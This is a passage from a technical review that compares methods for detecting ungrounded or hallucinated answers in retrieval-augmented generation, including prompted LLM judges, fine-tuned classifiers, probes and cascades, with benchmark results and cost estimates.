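Ignoring very short spans would remove some false alarms but would also hide a wrong digit or date. A better option is to use two thresholds. For example, the detector could mark tokens that score above 0.5 but flag the answer only if at least one scores above 0.9. Labelled answers are enough to choose the higher threshold, and they take much less work to collect than labelled words.

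Imprecise marks can also help a system choose between answers. Niu and colleagues took pairs of responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and used their fine-tuned Llama-2-13B to mark the ungrounded spans in each. Choosing at random gave an ungrounded response 9.8% of the time, while choosing the response with fewer marked spans reduced this to 5.6%.

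## How reliable is a prompted language model as a judge of groundedness?

Some vendors sell ready-made judges. Databricks' *Built-in LLM judges*, for instance, lists a groundedness judge that needs no reference answers. How well such a judge works depends heavily on its prompt. The same model may miss nearly every ungrounded answer with one prompt and catch most of them with another.

### Four designs

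In the simplest design, the judge gives one verdict on the whole answer. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested such a prompt in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*. It contains the question, the context and the answer, and instructs the judge to think step by step and output "Accurate" or "Inaccurate". An answer is inaccurate if it contradicts the context or can't be verified from it. The correct verdict on the warranty answer is "Inaccurate".

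The second design splits the answer into claims. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) uses one prompt to break the answer into short statements and another to get a brief explanation and a yes-or-no verdict for each. A good judge would return "yes" for the claim about parts and "no" for the claims about labour and online filing.

The third uses several judges. FACTS Grounding, Google's benchmark of how closely models keep to a supplied document, originally used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each judge scores a model by the percentage of its answers that pass, and the benchmark averages the three scores. The judges don't vote on individual answers, so if two flag the warranty answer and one passes it, it counts as a third of a grounded answer. The judges also disqualify answers that avoid the question, such as "The warranty covers various things", because an almost empty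 answer is easy to ground.

The fourth, FaithJudge, puts labelled examples about the same document into the prompt. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduced it in 2025. For the warranty answer, the prompt would include other models' answers about the same warranty, with the errors that people had marked. One might be "All repairs are free for two years", with a note pointing to the sentence that covers labour for one year.

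### The share of claims supported

Ragas reports the score

F = |V| / |S|,

where |S| is the number of statements in the answer and |V| is the number that the judge finds supported. The warranty answer scores 1/3.

Like the averaged entailment score described earlier, the share of supported statements can stay high when a long answer contains one serious error. With one unsupported statement among n, the score is 1 − 1/n, or 0.94 when n is 18. A team that accepts scores of 0.9 and above would pass any answer of ten or more statements with only one unsupported. A model could also raise its score by copying more sentences from the context.

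Ragas' documentation, *Faithfulness*, defines a response as faithful only if the context supports all its claims, which means flagging every score below 1. This rule catches isolated errors but, as with marked words, raises more false alarms on longer answers.

Es and colleagues tested Ragas on 50 questions about recent events. ChatGPT answered each question once with the relevant Wikipedia text and once without, and two people chose the more faithful answer. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, Ragas matched the human choice 95% of the time. When GPT-3.5 was simply asked to rate each answer from 0 to 10, its ratings matched 72% of the time, and when it was asked to pick the better answer, its choice matched only 54% of the time. But the comparison was easy, because ChatGPT had little information about the events when it answered without the text. The test also didn't require the judge to decide whether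 a single answer was grounded.

Splitting the text before judging it showed less benefit in a harder comparison. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* tested three prompts on four datasets of summaries: the Ragas prompt applied to separate claims, a FACTS Grounding prompt that labels each sentence, and a prompt that asks for reasoning and one verdict on the whole summary.

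| Prompt (average balanced accuracy, %) | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas, separate claims | 72.3 | 73.0 | 72.1 |
| FACTS Grounding, each sentence | 74.4 | 76.6 | 75.0 |
| Reasoning, whole summary | 73.2 | 77.4 | 76.2 |

All three judges did worst on the separate claims. Possible reasons are that false alarms accumulate and that a claim loses part of its meaning outside its sentence.

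### What labelled examples add

The researchers tested FaithJudge on FaithBench, the set of hard summaries described earlier. FaithBench has ten summaries of each article, and to judge one, the model saw the other nine with their human annotations. They left out borderline summaries and those whose only fault was a harmless addition. The middle column shows each model's best result from the three prompts above.

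| Judge on FaithBench (balanced accuracy, %) | Without examples | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.9 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 79.5 |
| o3-mini | 68.8 | 84.0 |

The best fine-tuned classifier in the comparison, HHEM-2.1, reached 66.7%. Examples helped every judge except the smallest Llama, and o3-mini gained 15 points. Adding more examples mainly made the judge catch more errors, but it also caused slightly more false alarms.

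FaithJudge also helped on RAGTruth, where the judge started out more accurate. With FaithJudge instead of the FACTS Grounding prompt, o3-mini's balanced accuracy rose from 75.1% to 85.1% on descriptions of businesses and from 81.6% to 85.4% on answers to questions.

These gains require human labels for other answers about the same document. A leaderboard that reuses its documents can pay for those labels once, but a company whose customers ask about new documents every day would keep needing new ones. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes about a passage, so the judge may partly be recognising errors that people have already marked. That would explain why adding three ordinary examples to the prompt made almost no difference to the judge on TRIVIA+.

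### Does the judge use its own knowledge?

FaithBench labels an addition "Benign" when common knowledge supports it but the article doesn't. A judge that relied only on the article would flag these additions, but FaithJudge with o3-mini passed 50 of the 84 summaries with this label (60%), compared with 74 of the 396 with an unwanted error (19%).

This is fairly direct evidence that what a judge model learned in training affects its verdicts on groundedness. If it learned that Pete Docter works at Pixar, it may not flag his added job title as an error. But the examples in the prompt were also labelled "Benign", which may have led the judge to accept such additions.

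Other evidence comes from grading short answers against a reference answer, which the judge should accept even when it conflicts with the model's own knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines cases where judges fail to do this. In *Task Matters* (2025), people checked 50 verdicts, and GPT-4o leaned towards its own knowledge in cases where it disagreed with the human checkers. The paper also reports that conflicting information hurt GPT-5.2 more than other models, and suggests that stronger models could make worse judges. This suggestion is based on how GPT-5.2 answers questions, not on tests of GPT-5.2 as a judge.

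Some prompts allow answers to use outside knowledge. The faithfulness prompt in *Play Favorites* (2025) lets an answer draw on the model's own knowledge, "even if unverifiable", unless the task requires grounding in the context. A judge given that prompt might be following its instructions if it treated the customer's question as general and accepted "Claims must be filed online".

### How much the wording matters

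Jacovi and colleagues compared seven prompts on responses that people had labelled. The published rates imply 62 ungrounded responses and 344 grounded ones. Each cell below gives the share of ungrounded responses caught, then the share of grounded ones wrongly flagged.

| Prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the response | 27% / 7% | 5% / 4% | 6% / 1% |
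| Label each sentence | 53% / 31% | 31% / 4% | 47% / 12% |
| Label each sentence, strictly | 66% / 35% | 44% / 5% | 68% / 17% |
| The strict prompt, with a second check | 74% / 49% | 63% / 21% | 82% / 39% |

GPT-4o caught 4 of the 62 ungrounded responses with the first prompt and 51 with the last. With a seventh prompt, adapted from a test of short factual answers, it caught only one. The first prompt clearly defines an inaccurate response, in much the same way as this reference defines an ungrounded one. Making the judge label every sentence and quote the supporting text seems to matter more than the definition does.

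Unlike the milder prompt above it, the strict prompt tells the judge to call a sentence unsupported unless the evidence is indisputable, and to avoid using all but trivial world knowledge. It also adds an example of an unsupported addition, "Bananas are cheaper than apples", for a context that only gives the colours of the two fruits. These few changes raised GPT-4o's catch rate by 21 points and its false alarm rate by 5. They should help the judge catch the sentence about online filing, which is the same kind of addition.

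These prompts differ in structure as well as wording. *JudgeSense* (2026), a general benchmark of judges' consistency, tests the effect of wording alone. It compares a judge's agreement with itself when the prompt is reworded to its agreement when the same prompt is repeated. Across 25 judges, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on a task with ordered ratings and by 0.057 or less on the others. Asking for a plain verdict may therefore be safer than asking for a score out of ten.

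### Newer judges

In December 2025, the second version of FACTS Grounding kept the original questions and documents but replaced the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and slightly changed the prompt. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) tested the old and new judges on 320 responses with human labels. The paper counts grounded responses as positive. This table lists the ungrounded ones first, with counts calculated from the paper's precision and recall.

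| Judge and prompt version | Ungrounded caught, of 68 | Grounded flagged, of 252 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, old | 19 | 54 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old | 10 | 3 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, old | 20 | 29 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5, old | 19 | 18 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new | 33 | 42 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5, new | 46 | 69 | 0.70 |

GPT-5 with the new prompt was clearly better than GPT-4o, but with the old prompt it was hardly better. The new prompt more than doubled the number of errors GPT-5 caught and nearly quadrupled its false alarms. The same prompt change made Gemini 2.0 Flash worse: it caught 7 errors instead of 23. A prompt that works well with one model therefore needs retesting when the model changes.

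Even the best judge here missed a third of the ungrounded responses, and 60% of its flags were false alarms. The responses answer requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens, so a judge may have many statements to check against a long text. The best models of 2026 may well do better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which date from 2025.

The judges' errors affect how to read the leaderboard. Gemini 2.5 Flash would label 77% of the 320 test responses as grounded and GPT-5 would label 64%, an average of 70%, compared with 79% according to the human labels. Google DeepMind (2025) ranked 15 models on a set of benchmarks that includes this one. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, GPT-5 scored 69.6% on grounding, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%. The leading models probably give ungrounded answers less often than the 30% these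 scores imply, since false alarms probably account for a good part of that figure.

### Strict judges and favourites

Different judges can give very different error rates for the same responses. In the first version of FACTS Grounding, Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge passed 91% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's public-set responses, while GPT-4o passed 82%. For o1-preview's responses, the pass rates were 69% and 50%. GPT-4o was stricter for all nine tested models, by 9 to 21 percentage points. The models' ranking changed much less between judges than their scores did, so a single judge is better for ranking models than for measuring how often they fail.

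A judge's strictness can also change how much a repair appears to help. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* used several automatic judges to measure how much ungrounded text remained after a repair step. Their verdicts agreed poorly, and their estimates of the repair's effect differed substantially.

Judges' favouritism towards their own outputs seems to be a smaller problem in groundedness tests. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. Part of that gap could reflect a real difference in quality. The published scores for the three judge models alone give an average advantage of about 2 points, well below the differences in strictness.

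The FaithJudge researchers had three models judge one another on 511 responses each.

| Responses flagged | Judge: o3-mini | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| By o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| By Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

Gemini flagged fewer of its own responses than the other judges did, but it was lenient to all three models and flagged even fewer of o3-mini's. Llama may have somewhat favoured its own responses (last column). It flagged 19 and 30 more responses than o3-mini did from the other two models, but only 5 more of its own.

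The clearest evidence of family bias comes from preference judging, where the judge picks the better of two answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) compared judges from four open model families on the same pairs of answers. All four supported their own family's answers more than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Text from their own family was also easier for the judges to predict, which may explain part of the effect. The bias may well be weaker in groundedness judging, because whether a document supports a claim is less a matter of taste than which answer is better.

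### The mental-health study

The lowest figures for a judge come from a different task. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions in Mental Health Chatbot Responses*, Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026) collected 4,418 exchanges with chatbots, 87 of which contained a hallucination. Three people from different groups, such as clinicians, patients and carers, labelled each exchange, and a senior expert decided when they disagreed.

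As a judge, GPT-4o-mini caught 9.3% of the hallucinations, or about 8 of the 87. GPT-5 caught 15.4% and o3 caught 7.6%. The judges saw only the user's message and the chatbot's response, with no source document, so catching an invented drug called "Anxiolyze-500" required prior knowledge that no such drug exists. Agreement between the annotators also partly reflects what people consider appropriate in therapy. The low figures are therefore weak evidence of how well a judge can compare an answer with a manual.

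Hussain and colleagues' own method uses a language model to score fifteen features in five areas, including invented names, contradictions, hedging and professional tone. A conventional classifier trained on the human labels then predicts a verdict from these scores, with an F1 of 0.717.

That result is less impressive than it looks. The reported precision, recall and accuracy imply that roughly half the test cases were hallucinations, so flagging every case would give an F1 of about 0.67. Simple text statistics, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.661 without any language model. GPT-5's F1 was only 0.15, but its figures imply that about 4% of its test cases were hallucinations. At that rate, the new method would score only about 0.19.

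Balanced accuracy gives a fairer comparison. It is about 0.73 for the new method, 0.56 for GPT-5 and 0.55 for GPT-4o-mini, so the features and training helped. But at the 2% rate in the full collection, the method would raise about 15 false alarms for every correct flag.

### Verdicts that change

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer. If it flags a borderline answer with probability p on each independent run, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 42% for p = 0.7 and at most 50% for any p.

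Awuni and colleagues use this limit to separate random inconsistency from bias. When they swapped the order of the two answers, the judges chose a different winner in 55.4% of pairs, more than random inconsistency could produce. The judges favoured whichever answer came first. This result also comes from preference judging with older open models. A groundedness judge usually reads one answer at a time, so this order bias doesn't arise, but its borderline verdicts can still vary from run to run. Repeating the judgement on a sample of answers would show how often this happens.

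Verdicts can also change because the vendor replaces the model. TrustList's *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash API calls reroute to newer models* reports that from 1 December 2026, Google sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the two current FACTS Grounding judges, to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A company that had tuned its prompt and threshold for the old model would then be using a different judge without having changed its own software. If it had kept a few hundred answers with human labels, it could measure the new judge's catch rate and false alarms before relying on it.

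## Which family does best when all check the same answers?

Scores from separate papers seldom show which family is better, because the papers use different answers, labels and thresholds. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 make a fairer comparison by running all their detectors on the same answers, but they disagree about which family is best. The main reasons seem to be differences in which detectors had been trained on the test dataset and in how much text each detector judged at once.

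### Sentence by sentence

Bouke compared detectors on single sentences from RAGTruth, TofuEval (summaries of meetings) and RAGBench (short answers to questions, labelled by GPT-4-turbo). He put no source document in both the development and test data, so no detector could benefit from earlier exposure to a test document. In the test data, 213 of the 1,591 RAGTruth sentences are ungrounded, as are 187 of the 973 from TofuEval and 309 of the 1,194 from RAGBench.

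The general NLI model compared each sentence with five chunks of the context and kept the best match. AlignScore and MiniCheck ran both this way and with the full context. The judge, a prompted model with 14 billion parameters, estimated the probability that each sentence was supported. Bouke also included ContextCite, which leaves out random parts of the context to estimate how much each part contributed to a sentence.

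Bouke's own detector needs no training. A language model, the scorer, calculates how probable each token of the finished sentence is, once with the context and once without it. The score is

gap = average over the sentence's tokens of [log P(token with context) − log P(token without context)].

Suppose the average log probability of "Labour is covered for one year" is −0.4 with the warranty text and −2.1 without it, a gap of 1.7. For "Claims must be filed online", the averages are −1.6 and −1.7, a gap of only 0.1. A small gap means the context did little to make the sentence likely, so the detector treats the sentence as suspicious. A second version feeds six measures of this kind into a small trained classifier, along with the sentence's length and how unlikely it is overall under the model.

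The table gives the better result for detectors that ran in more than one way.

| Detector (AUROC for sentences) | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| General NLI model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| Likelihood gap | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Likelihood measures with classifier | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
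| LLM judge, 14 billion parameters | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The judge came first on all three datasets. Its lead over MiniCheck on RAGTruth is only 2 points, but with 213 ungrounded sentences, each score is uncertain by about 3.5 points either way. Its 9-point lead on TofuEval is more convincing, although the test sentences come from only 20 meetings.

Every detector did worst on RAGBench. MiniCheck lost 18 points compared with RAGTruth, and the judge lost 14. Bouke says his own detector did worst there because the scorer can often answer a factual question from memory, so removing the context changes little. That can't explain the drop for MiniCheck or AlignScore, which don't compare the sentence's probability with and without the context.

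Bouke also cut the RAGBench contexts off at 1,800 tokens, and about 23% of the cases lost some text. If the cut removed the supporting passage, a good detector would flag a sentence labeled as grounded. Mistakes in GPT-4-turbo's labels would also lower the scores, though perhaps less for a judge that tends to make the same mistakes. The question-answering format probably doesn't explain the low scores, since the likelihood measures scored 0.800 on RAGTruth's questions, higher than on its other two tasks.

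Unlike a bare score, the likelihood method can show a reviewer which chunk of context matters most to each sentence. It finds that chunk by removing one chunk at a time. Three annotators checked 120 grounded sentences and found that the chunk it identified fully or partly supported 82.5% of them.

### Whole answers and the effect of training

Parchiev and colleagues compared fine-tuned encoders, judges and probes on whole RAGTruth answers. A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal states of a language model, in this case Qwen3-4B, as it processes a context and an answer. The researchers also tested two models as judges. They tested GPT-5.4-mini with only a prompt, and Qwen3-4B first with only a prompt and then after training an adapter on RAGTruth's labelled answers.

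Each cell gives AUROC, then F1. The F1 scores for flagging every answer follow from the share of ungrounded answers in each part of the RAGTruth test set.

| Detector (AUROC / F1, %) | Questions | Summaries | Business descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 50 / 30 | 50 / 37 | 50 / 78 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned | 81.6 / 51.4 | 63.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 78.3 |
| ModernBERT-large, fine-tuned | 80.2 / 48.9 | 62.2 / 27.5 | 79.6 / 82.6 |
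| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 76.1 / 43.9 | 64.2 / 41.1 | 79.0 / 75.1 |
| Probe on Qwen3-4B | 86.9 / 60.6 | 82.8 / 57.2 | 85.3 / 83.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompted | 88.8 / 60.0 | 82.0 / 57.3 | 86.8 / 86.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 93.5 / 71.4 | 91.8 / 71.6 | 93.4 / 91.0 |

The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B beat GPT-5.4-mini by 5 to 10 AUROC points. But it had trained on answers from the same dataset, written by the same six models and labeled under the same conventions. GPT-5.4-mini had no examples to learn those conventions from, such as the rule about empty Wi-Fi fields. Training raised Qwen3-4B's AUROC by 14 to 28 points, more than the gap between most families in the table.

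It is unclear how much of that gain would carry over to other material. Parchiev and colleagues warn that accuracy depends on how well the training data match the new domain. LettuceDetect, which was also trained on RAGTruth, did much worse on the RAGognize dataset.

The encoders had a lower F1 on summaries than flagging everything would have earned. DeBERTa's AUROC on business descriptions was at chance, and its F1 of 78.3% was no better than the score for flagging everything.

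These results probably understate what encoders can do. LettuceDetect's large version uses the same ModernBERT encoder and was also trained on RAGTruth, yet its F1 on summaries was 59.7%, compared with 27.5% here. LettuceDetect was trained on the specific words marked as errors, and Parchiev and colleagues trained their encoders only through adapters. Either difference could explain the gap, so the low scores on summaries are weak evidence against encoders as a family.

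The order was similar on answers that Qwen3-4B wrote to questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, but the margin was smaller. The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 87.0% and GPT-5.4-mini 84.6%, followed by the best probe (78.4%) and DeBERTa (77.7%). Qwen3-4B scored 63.6% when prompted to judge its own answers. The best measure of the model's uncertainty while writing scored 69.0%.

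### Marking the words

Parchiev and colleagues also had the detectors mark ungrounded words in the English part of PsiloQA.

| Detector (%) | F1 for characters | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompted | 72.4 | 59.6 |
| Best probe on Qwen3-4B | 73.2 | 61.2 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned | 73.2 | 63.2 |
| ModernBERT-large, fine-tuned | 73.4 | 63.5 |
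| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 74.8 | 69.3 |

Prompted Qwen3-4B found almost none of the ungrounded text. It had to copy the answer and insert tags around the unsupported words, and it may have failed to produce usable tags. The same model ranked whole RAGTruth answers well above chance, so it evidently had some ability to detect the errors.

The other detectors have similar F1 scores, which are less impressive than they look because marking everything as ungrounded would score about 68%. That estimate comes from the failed detector's average precision, which suggests that about half of the characters in this test are ungrounded. The overlap scores separate the detectors better, and the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B leads by about 6 points. Like mmBERT, it may have gained from learning to mark text the way GPT-4o does.

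### Detectors as gates

A detector's ability to rank answers matters if a system withholds its most suspicious ones. Parchiev and colleagues tried this with assistants that answer from stored records of past conversations. Each detector withheld 20% of the answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged how many of the remaining ones were ungrounded.

| Ungrounded share of the answers shown (%) | Mem0 | LightMem |
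|---|---|---|
| No detector | 35.1 | 33.1 |
| Probe on the answering model | 25.3 | 26.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as a judge | 23.2 | 22.1 |
| Perfect detector | 19 | 16 |

The last row gives the calculated result for a perfect detector. On Mem0, it would remove 20 ungrounded answers from every 100, leaving 15 ungrounded answers among the remaining 80. GPT-5.4-mini came fairly close to this limit on Mem0, but its lead over the probe may be partly an artefact of the labels, which came from another language model.

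### When the order changes

*Grounding Probes* reports nearly the opposite order on RAGTruth's 2,700 test answers. The 770-million-parameter version of MiniCheck had an AUROC of 0.663, and a prompted Qwen2.5-3B had 0.661. LettuceDetect's base version scored 0.840 and its large version 0.864, while probes on four language models scored between 0.879 and 0.894. Two of the paper's three authors, Kovács and Recski, also created LettuceDetect.

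LettuceDetect and the probes were trained on RAGTruth, while MiniCheck and the judge were not. Having seen a particular model's writing in training seems to explain little of the probes' advantage, since leaving a model's answers out of the training data lowered AUROC by only about 0.02.

The amount of text per check may matter more. *Grounding Probes* gave MiniCheck and the judges the whole answer, whereas Bouke gave them one sentence at a time. MiniCheck scored 0.663 on whole answers and 0.831 on sentences. Prompted models with 14 billion parameters scored 0.728 on whole answers and 0.853 on sentences. Ranking answers and ranking sentences are different tests, so these gaps don't exactly measure the benefit of splitting answers into sentences, but they fit Jacovi and colleagues' finding that judges catch far more errors when they have to label every sentence.

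A judge's score also depends heavily on its prompt and model. Prompted Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.418 in *Grounding Probes*, worse than chance. In *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026), the same model reached 0.688 on RAGTruth's questions with a prompt chosen from four using training data.

Volodichev and colleagues compared nine prompted judges with MiniCheck-7B, HHEM-2.1-Open and their own probes. They used RAGTruth's questions, TRIVIA+ and HaluBench, a collection of question-answering data from six sources. They trained the probes separately on each dataset and set the thresholds for all detectors on validation data.

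| Detector (AUROC / F1, %) | RAGTruth questions | HaluBench | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R7B, prompted | 50.1 / 30.2 | 60.4 / 63.4 | 62.4 / 53.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 68.8 / 36.3 | 75.4 / 68.4 | 68.8 / 56.4 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 85.2 / 56.3 | 70.3 / 66.3 | 72.6 / 60.4 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 88.1 / 57.8 | 82.2 / 71.7 | 75.1 / 61.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, prompted | 90.9 / 62.3 | 85.9 / 75.5 | 78.6 / 65.5 |
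| Probe on Qwen3-4B | 87.5 / 56.6 | 87.7 / 77.6 | 82.0 / 67.4 |

Qwen3.5-9B, the best judge, beat both ready-made classifiers on every dataset, but it led MiniCheck-7B by only about 3 or 4 AUROC points. The best and worst judges were 41 points apart on RAGTruth's questions. A team that picks a judge by size alone could therefore lose far more than it would gain by choosing the right family.

HHEM's AUROC was at least 12 points higher on RAGTruth's questions than on the other two datasets. MiniCheck-7B scored 88.1% on whole RAGTruth answers, so the small MiniCheck model's poor result in *Grounding Probes* doesn't apply to every MiniCheck model.

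Volodichev and colleagues first corrected a length bias in HaluBench. Two thirds of the benchmark comes from HaluEval, where the grounded answers were mostly short names and the ungrounded ones long sentences, so a detector that only counted words had an AUROC of 0.970. They removed HaluEval answers until both kinds had the same lengths, which cut HaluBench from 14,900 answers to 6,008. Scores on the original version, which other studies use, may partly reflect answer length.

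### Six applications and a commercial product

Sardana (2025), in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, tested five detectors on six question-answering datasets. GPT-4o-mini served as the judge. Two others were HHEM and Lynx, the fine-tuned classifiers described earlier. The fourth was Prometheus 2, a language model fine-tuned to rate answers from 1 to 5. The fifth, the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM), also ran on GPT-4o-mini and combines the model's assessment of the answer with agreement among repeated samples and token probabilities.

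| Dataset | Subject | Best detectors by AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| FinQA | Financial reports, often with arithmetic | TLM and the judge |
| FinanceBench | Simpler questions about company filings | TLM and the judge |
| DROP | Counting and comparing facts in a passage | TLM, then the judge |
| CovidQA | Research on Covid-19 | TLM, then Prometheus and the judge |
| PubmedQA | Medical abstracts | Prometheus and TLM |
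| ELI5 | Simple explanations of complex subjects | Prometheus and TLM, neither very accurate |

TLM was among the best on all six. Cleanlab makes TLM, hosts the benchmark's code and published a version of the article, by Sardana and Mueller (2025), on its website under the same title. The public code makes the results easier to check, but Cleanlab had an interest in the outcome, so someone outside the company should test TLM.

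The benchmark also partly measures correctness, because Sardana counts any incorrect answer as a hallucination. If HHEM passes an answer that faithfully repeats an outdated document, that counts as a miss. Under the sample prompt, the judge evaluates whether the answer is "good and accurate", which is closer to what the labels measure.

Many of the errors are also ungrounded. In an ELI5 example, the context says nitrogen-fixing bacteria live on the roots of legumes, but the answer names corn and wheat. The results are therefore still informative, particularly on DROP, where only TLM and the judge were much use. DROP involves counting and comparison, which require several steps, and both detectors used a general language model that can work through them.

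Two details of the set-up limit the comparison further. Sardana adapted Prometheus's scoring instructions to each dataset, which may have helped Prometheus on PubmedQA, where the instructions list faults such as unsupported claims and speculation. Lynx had been trained on four of the six datasets, so Sardana reports its results only on FinQA and ELI5, and it led on neither.

### What a check costs

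Bouke estimated the computation per sentence, in billions of arithmetic operations (GFLOPs), from the number of passes through the model, the tokens processed and the model's size.

| Detector on RAGTruth | GFLOPs per sentence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood gap, scorer with 1.5 billion parameters | 429 | 0.717 |
| MiniCheck, full context | 717 | 0.831 |
| Likelihood measures with classifier, scorer with 14 billion parameters | 17,897 | 0.773 |
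| LLM judge, 14 billion parameters | 20,376 | 0.853 |

On RAGTruth, the judge scored 2 points higher in AUROC than MiniCheck but used about 28 times as much computation. On TofuEval, a similar increase in computation came with a 9-point gain. The small likelihood detector uses the least computation, but MiniCheck is much more accurate and uses less than twice as much. The likelihood method therefore mainly suits people who can't use a trained checker or who want the detector to point to a supporting passage.

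Much of the judge's computation goes into processing the context again for every sentence, while a span detector handles the whole answer in one pass. On an A100 graphics card, *Grounding Probes* measured an average of 53 milliseconds per answer for LettuceDetect's base version and 81 for its large one. The probes took from 60 milliseconds with a 3-billion-parameter model to 198 with a 14-billion-parameter one.

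Writing out reasoning takes far longer. Bai and colleagues report that their fine-tuned classifiers took 34 to 38 seconds to check a long claim against a long document, compared with about 50 seconds for leading commercial models. The classifiers also cost between a sixth and a third as much. The cost estimate counts only the time the graphics card spent on the checks, so a company that rents a card and leaves it idle much of the day would save less.

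The price of a check doesn't always reflect how much computation it uses. Checking one claim against 2,000 tokens of text with the decision model Jev costs less than a hundredth of a cent. For many companies, the delay and the time employees spend on false alarms will matter more than the price.

### Where the results agree and where they vary

Capable judges did well in all these comparisons without training on the test dataset. The 14-billion-parameter judge came first in Bouke's study, Qwen3.5-9B beat the ready-made classifiers, and GPT-5.4-mini lost clearly only to a model trained on RAGTruth. No study used one of the strongest models of late 2026 as a judge, so their results probably understate how well an expensive judge can do. Small prompted models were unreliable in every study that included them.

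The studies also agree that labelled data from the same source as the answers being checked help greatly. The best trained detector beat the best prompted judge on most of the datasets used to compare them. This advantage can disappear on data from other sources. When Volodichev and colleagues fitted simple attention-based detectors on one source within HaluBench and applied them to the other five, one detector's AUROC fell by 0.15 to chance level, though two others lost almost nothing.

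The ranking varies more by task. Summaries separated strong detectors from weak ones in Parchiev and colleagues' results, and every probe in *Grounding Probes* did worst on them. In Sardana's benchmark, general language models had an advantage on arithmetic and counting. The general NLI model trailed MiniCheck by 11 points on RAGTruth sentences but by only 1 on RAGBench, where all the detectors did poorly.

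Giving a trained checker more context seems to help as long as the text fits. On RAGTruth, MiniCheck's AUROC rose from 0.792 with separate chunks to 0.831 with the full context, and AlignScore's rose from 0.765 to 0.791. But RAGTruth's contexts are short. The fine-tuned classifier that Chen and colleagues tested lost more accuracy on long contexts than their judge did. None of the comparisons here reports results by context length.

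None of these comparisons include embedding similarity, so its place in the next table is based on separate tests, including the one where it flagged every grounded answer in HaluEval. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) reverses the usual score on that dataset, treating higher similarity as more suspicious, because HaluEval's prompted errors tend to overlap more with the source than its correct answers do.

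| Family | Tends to succeed when | Tends to fail when | Cost per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | The answer is off topic or comes from the wrong document | The error reuses the context's wording | Very low |
| General NLI model | One short passage settles the claim | The evidence is scattered or the claim needs arithmetic | Low, but grows with the number of passages |
| Fine-tuned classifier | It checks single claims on material like its training data | The domain or labelling rules change, or a small model gets a long answer all at once | Low, unless it writes out reasoning |
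| Span detector | The answers and marking style resemble its training data | The answers come from elsewhere, or the error is a missing word | Low, with one pass per answer |
| LLM judge | A capable model checks each sentence under a strict prompt | The model is small, the prompt is lenient, or one verdict has to cover a long answer | High if it rereads the context for every sentence |
| Probe on a language model | Labelled answers from the same source are available | It moves to a new domain without new labels | Moderate, with one pass through the language model |

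## Does combining detectors beat the best single one?

Different types of detector tend to fail on different answers, so a combination might catch errors that a single detector would miss. One design is a cascade, in which a detector that needs little compute checks every claim and the system accepts only its confident verdicts. The remaining claims go to a detector that needs more compute, and its verdict is final. Another is a panel, in which several detectors check the same claim and a rule such as a majority vote combines their verdicts.

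If a detector gives a claim probability p of being supported, its confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. Suppose the first detector in a cascade takes little compute and gives the warranty claim about parts a probability of 0.97, the one about labour 0.04 and the one about online filing 0.65. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the cascade accepts the parts claim, flags the labour claim and passes the online filing claim to the next detector.

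### What a cascade costs

The average cost of checking a claim is

cost = c₁ + e × c₂,

where c₁ is the price of the cheap detector, c₂ the price of the expensive one, and e the share of claims passed on.

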